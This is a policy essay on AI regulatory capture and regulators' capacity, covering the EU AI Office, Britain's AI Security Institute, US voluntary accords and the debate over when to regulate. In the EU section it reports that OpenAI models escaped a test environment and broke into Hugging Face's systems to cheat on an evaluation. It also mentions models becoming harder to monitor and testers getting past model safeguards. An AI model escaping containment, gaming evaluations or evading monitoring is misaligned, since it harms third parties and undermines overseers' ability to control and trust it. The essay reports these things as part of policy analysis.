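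A company's threat to leave a market works like subversion in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, but it can cost the company much less, since it may only need to postpone a launch. The threat is less credible in a larger market. A company that abandons the EU gives up hundreds of millions of potential users, so the EU has far more leverage than a small country that regulates alone. Countries can gain leverage by adopting common rules, but then a company that influences those rules gets what it wants in all of those countries at once.

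The article's examples are less convincing than its logic. Lancieri and co-authors call Ireland's privacy regulator captured, but it eventually imposed large fines, and a slow cross-border procedure and legal disagreements explain some of the delay. Lancieri and co-authors also say that Mistral, a French AI company, partly captured the EU's process. In 2023 Mistral, which had a former French digital minister as an adviser and shareholder, lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models, and the French government argued for lighter rules. But the government also had its own reasons for wanting a national AI champion, and the EU imposed binding duties anyway. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes governments as complicit in the industry's influence, which may fit such cases better than the idea that companies overpower reluctant officials.

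### Which safeguards help

Fixed terms protect the head of an agency from dismissal after an unpopular decision, but only where politicians respect them. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often governors lost their jobs was a better guide to inflation. Fixed terms can fail in rich countries too. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the US Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, although the statute allowed removal only for specific causes such as neglect of duty.

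Protected funding has less evidence behind it. A compulsory levy on every firm, set by formula, would stop companies from taking their fees elsewhere and make it harder for politicians to punish a regulator through its budget. But if the regulator's income grew with the industry, it would still have a reason to want the industry to grow.

The evidence for overlapping regulators is stronger. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a schedule set in advance. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. The researchers linked the leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, and found no sign that supervisors' hopes of later jobs explained it. A second regulator helps here because it examines the same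 firm. Having two can make matters worse if firms can choose between them, as Countrywide did.

Public disclosure helps outsiders detect influence. Tran and colleagues could study who supplied evidence on AI rules because most US agencies have to publish the comments they receive. Under the 2020 aviation law, when a manufacturer appeals an FAA engineer's decision, its executives and the FAA's leaders can't discuss the case outside the formal process unless they disclose the conversation publicly. Disclosure won't help much if nobody reads the records, so it works best when journalists, researchers or rival firms have a reason to read them.

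Under the same law, people who join the FAA from a manufacturer can't oversee that company for a year. Certification staff who leave for a company they oversaw can't represent it before the agency for two years. Evidence on patent examiners suggests that such rules address a real problem, but evidence on financial enforcement suggests that the prospect of private work can also motivate officials to do their jobs well. For an AI regulator, long restrictions could deter the engineers it most needs. Stopping new recruits from working on their old employer's models seems to do less harm, provided the agency has enough staff to cover for them.

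Paying outside experts from public money can improve both skill and independence, as happened when Gujarat changed who paid its pollution auditors. The 2020 law requires the FAA to assemble teams that include specialists from other federal agencies, such as NASA and the Air Force, to advise on new large airliners. An AI regulator could borrow specialists from national laboratories, but it would still need its own staff who understand the advice.

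Simply giving a regulator more legal power doesn't protect its independence, as the banking studies of corrupt lending suggest.

### Whether delay prevents capture

Some critics of AI regulation argue for patience because of the danger of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may expose it to capture, because they seek expertise from the dominant companies. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* similarly argues that lawmakers without expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate.

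This is a good objection to writing detailed rules in ignorance, but if the government hires nobody while it waits, it will know no more than before, and companies will have more money, employees and political allies. Governments also often write late rules in a hurry after an accident. Manufacturers helped shape how the FAA delegated its work even though the agency had decades of experience and a mature statute.

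The response to the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths went better because the FDA already had chemists and inspectors who could carry out the 1938 law. A government that uses a delay to build up such a staff may resist capture better, but it is then preparing to regulate rather than just waiting.

One advantage of waiting is that, as AI spreads, insurers, hospitals, unions and business customers will learn what they want from the rules and may organise to demand it, which would weaken the imbalance that Stigler described. Rules written before then could favour the companies that already lead, and such rules can last. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new major airlines out for about 40 years. A government that regulates early can reduce this risk by giving its rules an expiry date and avoiding licences that only the largest developers can afford.

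## The capacity of today's AI regulators

Governments have started regulating AI without settling whether to wait for state capacity. The European Union passed its law before recruiting people to enforce it. Britain has recruited experts but has no AI law for them to enforce. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements, while California and New York have passed laws. South Korea has a law in force but has suspended its fines. These records are short, but by December 2026 they differed enough to compare.

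### The EU's law came before its staff

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Its AI Office can demand documents, interview company staff (Fortune, 2026), request access to a model and run its own evaluations. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the evaluator can answer to the regulator instead of the developer.

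The European Commission's AI Office has few people to use its powers. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The Commission's own count is slightly higher, at more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of the others fund research or promote the use of AI. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models.

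The American aviation office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, which was too few. The EU's evaluators have to cover every frontier developer that sells in Europe, and each developer releases far more models than Boeing releases aircraft designs. No one knows how many evaluators a model needs.

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027. If half of them go to the evaluators, that unit will have about 56 people at the end of 2027 and would then need to add roughly 35 a year to reach 160 by the end of 2030. That is possible, but the AI Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had planned in May 2024. Law Society's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*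 reported that plan at the time.

The AI Office started using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

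These requests came on top of informal talks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's main tool since 2025, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks fail. Dialogue takes few resources and helps officials learn how developers work, and it gives developers plenty of time to explain their view of the rules.

One of the incidents exposed a gap in the EU AI Act that more staff wouldn't close. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The Act requires developers to guard against losing control of their models, but it largely exempts testing before release. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the breach is a murky area for enforcement. EU legislators agreed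 the Act's main terms in December 2023, before AI agents could do anything like this. A government that had waited to regulate might have written a better clause, but until then it would have had no right to ask OpenAI about the incident.

The office also depends heavily on what companies report. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk describes, points out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. European banks similarly calculated their own risk weights, and some used that freedom to report less risk.

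### The duties that the EU postponed

The EU met its date for general-purpose models but not for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, moved the main duties back:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
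| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 because, it said, the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would enforce the rules. It originally wanted the duties to start a fixed time after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The EU therefore decided against making its rules wait for standards and guidance, but the dates it chose are the latest ones the Commission had proposed.

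The Commission was also behind with its own work. The Act required it to issue guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by February 2026, but it was still consulting on a draft that summer, according to *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) from WKO, Austria's chamber of commerce.

Campaigners disputed the reason for delay. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) argued that industry had itself slowed the standards. If so, companies helped to delay the standards and then gained from their absence, which is an easy form of subversion. MLex's *Civil society organizations urge swift implementation of EU AI Act* (2025) reports that another coalition, of 31 groups, warned in September 2025 that talk of stopping the clock would make national governments hesitate to create their authorities. Unfinished authorities then became part of the case for the postponement.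 Neither letter proves its point, since complicated standards often run late without obstruction, but the second describes a real risk of tying rules to readiness, which is that governments have less reason to get ready if they expect a delay.

The postponement didn't satisfy people who think the Act asks too much, either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because the demands on high-risk systems remain and Brussels has only given itself more time. The Omnibus did reduce some of the paperwork. The law firm Steptoe notes that some providers now give less information when they register, though registration remains compulsory. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

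Much of the enforcement will fall to national authorities, which vary widely. Ireland has designated 15, mostly existing regulators such as its central bank and its data protection authority. Each knows its industry and already has inspectors and legal powers, but each also needs someone who understands AI, in a country of little more than five million people. In Poland, a parliamentary committee was still approving a draft bill to create an oversight body as the August 2026 date approached, according to *Newsletter #103*.

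Many of these authorities are short of money. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, as saying that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing experts to better-paying technology companies. Zenner also warned that even solvent governments may hesitate to act against AI companies they are investing in.

The Omnibus moved some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, which now also oversees AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. But the procedural rules for that work were still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

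The EU kept to its timetable where one office had to deal with a handful of developers, but fell behind where 27 countries had to deal with thousands of firms. This fits the evidence from poorer countries that weak agencies are most likely to fail at tasks that require huge numbers of decisions, though France and Germany are not weak states.

### Britain hired experts first

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, before it had any AI law. The institute began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. According to its later recruitment material, the institute has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the European Business Review that Britain, with no AI law to implement,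 had over 150 people working on AI oversight, five times as many as the EU.

The institute used the money to build expertise. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some of them before release. It found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The institute shared its findings with developers, so some of that improvement may be due to its work. It also published Inspect, free software that other governments can use to test models.

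The institute can't require a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault the institute has found. Developers cooperate because they find the testing useful or want to stay on good terms with the government, and either reason could disappear. Voluntary access also makes it awkward for the institute to publish harsh findings about a company whose next model it wants to see.

The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI law and a single regulator, and Britain still had neither in December. Carothers's objection to sequencing is that the people in charge during a delay may never end it. This seems to apply to Britain's preparation period, which has no end date and has so far lasted three years.

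Still, if Parliament does legislate, Britain will already have many of the kinds of specialists the EU is trying to recruit, and they will have seen dozens of models. That is an advantage over a regulator that has to hire its staff after the law passes.

### American agreements and state laws

The US government's specialist body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, for which Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It can't compel companies, but in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models for evaluations the center was to lead, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. By November the center had no leader and was moving closer to the White House, according to Euronews'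 *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). A technical body that works under the president's staff may gain influence, but it will find it harder to contradict them.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let developers give national security agencies early access, during a 30-day window, to the frontier models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The framework for these reviews was confidential, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a company has followed it or whether officials have asked for anything difficult.

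On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. A task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence oversees it. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and told the companies to report incidents. In December it agreed deadlines with them. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

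This is fast by government standards, since the EU spent more than three years negotiating its AI Act. But the accord is nonbinding, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

Binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which covers some activity that the EU's law leaves out. New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures from January 2027 and creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to handle them. It gives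 developers 72 hours to report an incident.

These disclosure duties are easy to check, and the evidence from pollution control favours rules of this kind when a regulator is new. But the effect of the reports depends on who can understand them, and an emergency services office has little experience of judging AI models.

### Who checks the auditors

The accord lets the six companies hire their own auditors, and it is unclear who, if anyone, will check those auditors. Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their own auditors until an experiment changed the arrangement, and false passes fell by 80%. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the client, though AI developers and large audit firms have more reputation to lose than a textile plant. AI audits also have no equivalent of repeating a smoke reading two weeks later to check the first.

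The deadline may make this worse. The companies had four weeks from the agreement on 3 December to the end of the month, so most will probably choose an organisation they already know. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and the ones able to do so depend on developers for access.

Financial auditing in the United States once had a similar problem. Accountants largely policed themselves until 2002, when Congress responded to the collapse of Enron and other scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. AI auditing has no comparable inspector and no agreed standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the natural candidate for inspector, but it is small and had no leader as of November.

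The same gap appeared in 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden White House that independent experts would carry out some of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Four of the seven (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have also signed the new accord.

### South Korea and Vietnam

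South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and have extra duties for "high-impact" uses and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to hold back most investigations, except after serious harm such as a death.

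Suspending the fines gives companies time to learn the rules, but suspending investigations does more harm because officials learn to regulate by working on cases. A milder approach would be to investigate from the first day and issue warnings instead of fines.

Vietnam, where income per person is about $5,000 a year, passed a general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems by risk. It leaves much of the detail, including the list of high-risk systems, to later government decisions. Systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance.

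Vietnam's AI law resembles the EU's, so it could copy a rich country's institutions without reproducing what they do. It might avoid that because Vietnam's ministries can fill in the details as they learn. But whether officials end up selling exemptions also depends on those details, and most of the law's duties have not applied for long enough to know if that will happen.

### What the different orders show

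Regulators' penalties differ even more than their staffing. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a firm obeys only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least the cost of complying. The table assumes a 50% chance of being caught and, for the EU, a developer with a turnover of €40 billion.

| Regime | Largest fine | Costliest duty the fine can support |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | €1.2 billion | €600 million |
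| California, per violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| South Korea, once fines begin | 30 million won | 15 million won, about $10,000 |
| Britain's institute and the White House Accord | None | None |

This is crude, because companies also care about their reputations, and California can fine a company for each violation. Still, it suggests that the California and Korean fines are large enough to enforce paperwork rules but not to make a company delay a valuable release. The EU's fine is large enough to do that, but a company facing a €1.2 billion fine would also spend heavily to avoid it. The EU is therefore more likely to be limited by its ability to detect violations and sustain long court cases than by the size of its fines.

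Legislating first gave the EU a right to information and a reason to hire, and it had questioned developers within weeks. It also left the EU with partly outdated rules and deadlines that it missed. Hiring first gave Britain the better technical team but no way to compel companies to do anything. The American accord produced dates within ten weeks, but the companies can ignore them. The British result counts against the claim that governments can build expertise only by enforcing rules. Britain's institute learned a great deal from voluntary testing, though it hasn't learned how to defend a decision against a company's lawyers.

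The comparison can't show which order makes AI safer. Developers release much the same models everywhere, so a safeguard that a company adds because of EU rules, or because British testers found a flaw, also protects people in other countries, which leaves no clean control group. The governments also started from different positions. London already had many AI researchers, partly because Google DeepMind is based there, and the EU has a market that companies can hardly abandon, so Britain and the EU might each have gained less from the other's order.

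It is also too early to learn much from the AI Office's record. By early December, it had held its main powers for four months, and its publicly known steps had gone no further than asking for information. Anyone who judged the GDPR after four months would have learned almost nothing about it, since Ireland's data protection authority took more than four years to decide its best-known complaints.

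### Pay and hiring

AI regulators are recruiting from the same small group of people. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, calls talent the biggest bottleneck for the EU's AI Office. It notes that the British and American institutes made hiring people with experience at frontier companies a performance target.

Britain freed its institute from much of the civil service bureaucracy and has advertised research salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for a British official but low for a senior researcher at an AI company. Ordinary federal pay in the United States is capped just below $200,000. The Commission's new posts are on contracts, which EU rules normally reserve for EU citizens and limit to about six years. The citizenship rule excludes most British and American specialists, and the time limit means people may leave just as they become good at the job. Transformer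 reported that at least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025.

Budgets restrict hiring as well. Agence Europe reports that nine member states have objected to a proposal for 2,500 extra posts in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Those posts are for the whole EU administration, and only a few would be for AI, but an office that wants 160 people has to compete for a share of them.

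Experts care about more than pay. *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, tells applicants that the office, unlike the AI safety institutes, can force developers to correct or recall a model. Someone who left a company because managers ignored safety advice might accept a lower salary to work for a regulator with that power. If enough people feel this way, binding powers help with recruitment, which is a small point in favour of regulating early.

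### Whether AI tools can stretch a small staff

AI could help a small regulator with reading, sorting and testing. A model can compare a developer's latest safety report with the previous one, check it against the law's requirements, and run thousands of test questions overnight. Britain's Inspect software already automates part of the testing. In the subversion model, this raises the chance of detection without adding to the payroll.

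AI tools speed up only some of the work, so the overall gain is smaller than the speed of the tools suggests. If 60% of the evaluators' time goes to tasks that AI makes five times as fast, work that took 100 hours takes 52 (40 + 12), and 36 people can do the work of about 69. Even if those tasks took no time, 36 people could do the work of only 90. The remaining hours go to meetings with companies, deciding what results mean, and legal procedure, which held up the FDA's review of old drugs for decades.

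Governments are only beginning to use AI in their own work. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has proposed an "only once" rule under which firms would report data a single time and AI would help authorities use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen wants AI to cut how often EU businesses*). In October 2026, outside advisers urged the Commission to run AI pilots in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027, and warned that efficiency gains would depend on administrative change (EconoTimes, 2026, *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes*).

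In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, and within weeks employees told CNN that it sometimes cited studies that didn't exist. Models have improved enormously since then, so those errors are a weaker guide to future performance, but someone still has to check the output, and a regulator needs experts for that.

AI tools can't analyse evidence that a company has withheld, so they help regulators most where the law already requires disclosure. Developers can also use AI to produce longer reports and better legal arguments, so a regulator that reads faster with AI may have more to read.

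Dependence on the industry is a harder problem. The most capable models come from the companies that an AI regulator oversees, so the regulator would be using one developer's product to judge that developer or its competitors. It could run open models on its own computers, but these are usually weaker. It could also check one company's model with another's, but it would still be relying on the industry. Regulators would also have to decide which cases staff should handle without AI. A junior official who never works through a safety report without help may not learn to recognise a bad one, and the office will need that skill when the tool is wrong.

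## Waiting, preparing or regulating now: the case for each in AI

People disagreed about when to regulate new technology long before there were AI companies. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but has little idea what harm it will do. In Collingridge's words, quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the harm is plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

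Technologies get harder to control over time, partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups form that have an interest in keeping a technology and obstruct later controls on it.

The Collingridge dilemma doesn't favour any particular timetable for regulation. People who want to wait stress how little is known about a technology early on, while people who want to act now stress how hard it is to control later. Collingridge's own remedies were more modest, and Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that most writers who cite the dilemma neglect them. The remedies include making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and not depending on a few very large, specialised facilities. Frontier AI does badly on the last of these, because a handful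 of companies build it in enormous data centres.

The dilemma also assumes that knowledge comes with time, but a government could wait for years and learn very little while developers hold most of the evidence.

### Waiting

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology, argues for "permissionless innovation", which lets people try new things without first proving them safe. As Winter and Bullock describe the position for AI, governments would enforce existing laws and help companies agree on voluntary standards. Fraud and making a biological weapon, for example, are already crimes whether or not someone uses a chatbot to commit them.

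Early fears can also be wrong. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes the alarm over synthetic biology in 2010, after the biologist Craig Venter announced a cell with a genome designed on a computer. Congress held a hearing, and some commentators worried that amateurs would make dangerous viruses at home. A later study found that most home biologists were still learning the basics. This is only one case, and early fears about leaded petrol proved right.

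The stronger argument for waiting is that governments can't yet administer the strict rules that people propose. Guha and colleagues look at licensing, which would require developers to get permission to build or release a model. Engineers can design crash tests because they know what car crashes are like, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, so it is hard to decide what a licensing test should cover. Developers also update models constantly, and the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

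The FDA already licenses AI in medical devices and had approved 950 such devices by August 2024, including 221 in 2023. But each has a narrow purpose, and even for these the agency is still working out how much a product may change after approval. A general AI licensing body would have a harder job and less experience. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same research, estimates that setting one up would take months or years.

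Licensing could also entrench the biggest developers. If models become cheaper to train, more of them will cross the law's threshold, and the office will receive more applications than it planned for. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical expertise in government, similarly warns that gaps in tools and talent could make AI rules counterproductive.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, makes a different argument for restraint. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI at home, for instance in hiring or lending. The paper is about the development of more capable models, and it identifies three obstacles:

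- Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather.
- Countries tend to break agreements that cost them a strategic advantage, and closed governments can cheat more easily than open ones.
- AI also helps doctors, farmers and teachers, so limits on its development will have many opponents.

Koonin adds that bank supervisors have power over banks because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to use.

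These are good reasons not to rely on one country's licensing law to control AI everywhere, but weaker reasons to do nothing, which neither Koonin nor Guha and colleagues recommend. Koonin would require frontier developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents that a government body could inspect in confidence. Guha and colleagues want incident reporting, third-party audits paid for from a common pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, and a public body to inspect the auditors. They oppose a single AI super-regulator because at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI and know their own industries.

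But government staff have to understand the records and reports. Guha and colleagues mention that a US Justice Department programme for protecting civil rights from AI listed one attorney at the time, with a request for 24 more staff. If a government waits without hiring, it will receive evidence it can't use.

Replying to libertarians in particular, Winter and Bullock argue that the case for leaving AI alone usually depends on doubting that it will become very powerful. Few people who oppose strict rules on nuclear power stations would let individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI acquires military uses comparable to nuclear weapons, governments will step in whatever Thierer would prefer, and officials who have learned nothing about AI by then are likely to regulate it clumsily and harshly. On this argument, even someone who wants as little regulation as possible has a reason to fund competent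 regulators.

### Preparing first

Winter and Bullock call their version of preparing first "radical optionality". They assume that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can predict how. They also assume that a technology with AI's military importance will eventually need government oversight, so they want governments to spend heavily on preparing now and hold off on restrictive rules.

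Winter and Bullock's first priority is information. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models regularly report their safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but didn't oppose reporting itself, and the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock want Congress to bring back something similar. They would make non-sensitive information public, so that academics and campaigners can help check it, and send trade secrets only to a government office. Independent audits would follow.

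Employees can reveal what companies leave out of their reports. California's frontier AI law protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves managing those risks. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal.

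They also want governments to test models themselves and to subsidise independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research. Testing produces information about today's models and trains officials for later ones. In the US, they would start by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider remit.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments need to hire more experts than their current rules require, because an emergency would leave no time to recruit. They suggest a reserve corps of industry specialists whom the government could call on, and easier temporary transfers from companies. They would accept almost any financial cost, even for a measure with a 95% chance of being useless, because they think a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the money. That may be right about money, but skilled people are scarcer,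 and an engineer who joins a useless programme isn't available for a useful one.

One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede that they can't rule this out, but reply that keeping regulators incompetent is a poor way to prevent excessive regulation and that elected politicians should supervise them. They add that the measures they propose can't easily hurt anyone, since reporting duties and better salaries don't let officials ban products.

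This reply is only partly convincing. Reports and experts also make it easier to justify stricter rules later, which is much of their purpose. Harvey Wiley campaigned for the food and drug law that then enlarged his own bureau. Whether that counts as overuse depends on whether the later rules were good.

Winter and Bullock take more seriously the danger that a government could use its control over AI to entrench itself or punish its enemies, so they leave broader emergency powers off their list. They cite a dispute in which they believe the US Department of War misused such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation.

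A bigger weakness is that preparation can continue indefinitely. Britain has tested models for three years without passing the law its government promised. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this to argue against a hasty federal ban on state AI laws, which would be hard to reverse. But slow legislation might also leave a well-prepared regulator waiting years for the power to act. One remedy, which they mention briefly, is a rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous capability. Congress could pass such a rule in advance.

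### Regulating now

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models. Guha and colleagues write that the plan would require companies to test models before release, report incidents and submit to audits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also asked the Senate for licensing that year.

Supporters of binding duties can point out that companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements when they become inconvenient. A law also gives officials cases to learn from and a reason to ask for money, as the 1938 law did for the FDA.

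Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines that the major powers become alarmed and want to stop further development. They would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and inspect one another. Barnett then lists 15 developments that could make this harder and judges whether governments could reverse each one.

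| How reversible | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods, release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track, society dependent on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | Influence of AI companies, countries refusing inspection |

Most of the obstacles Barnett considers reversible are political, while those that are almost impossible to reverse are technical. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards. The largest open models are about one terabyte and fit on a cheap disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. So Barnett thinks governments have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model.

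Koonin says that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to develop capable AI, while Barnett thinks inspectors could find the largest training runs. For the most advanced models, Barnett seems closer to right today, because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a few factories make nearly all the best chips. But inspectors may not be able to find these runs for long. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 times a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 410 after five years at the low end of that range, or less than one chip after three years at the high end. The range is too wide to say when inspectors would lose track of such training. Barnett concludes that governments should act early because they may notice the point of no return only after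 passing it.

Barnett's immediate proposals are milder than the argument might suggest, and none would halt AI development. Governments would require chips to report their location, fund research on monitoring them, make developers report capabilities and incidents, and start talking to rival powers. This is closer to preparing first, with a few binding duties on chipmakers and developers. Strict measures would come later, if governments decide they need them.

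The main objection to writing detailed rules now is that they go out of date. In November 2022 China issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how ChatGPT quickly made them inadequate. The EU's AI Act and a US executive order, since revoked, both identified the most powerful models partly by the computing power used to train them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that developers then found they could also improve performance by having models reason for longer before answering, which these thresholds don't measure well. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, according to Winter and Bullock, the Chinese company DeepSeek built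 a leading model with a final training run that apparently cost under $6 million.

These cases show that lawmakers predict technology badly, but the damage depended on how easily they could correct the mistake. China issued further rules that took effect within nine months, while Congress might have needed years. A legislature that amends laws slowly should therefore leave technical thresholds to a regulator that can update them, as Winter and Bullock recommend, though this gives unelected officials more power.

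### Private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private regulators as a way around the shortage of state capacity. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer for harm caused by customers misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

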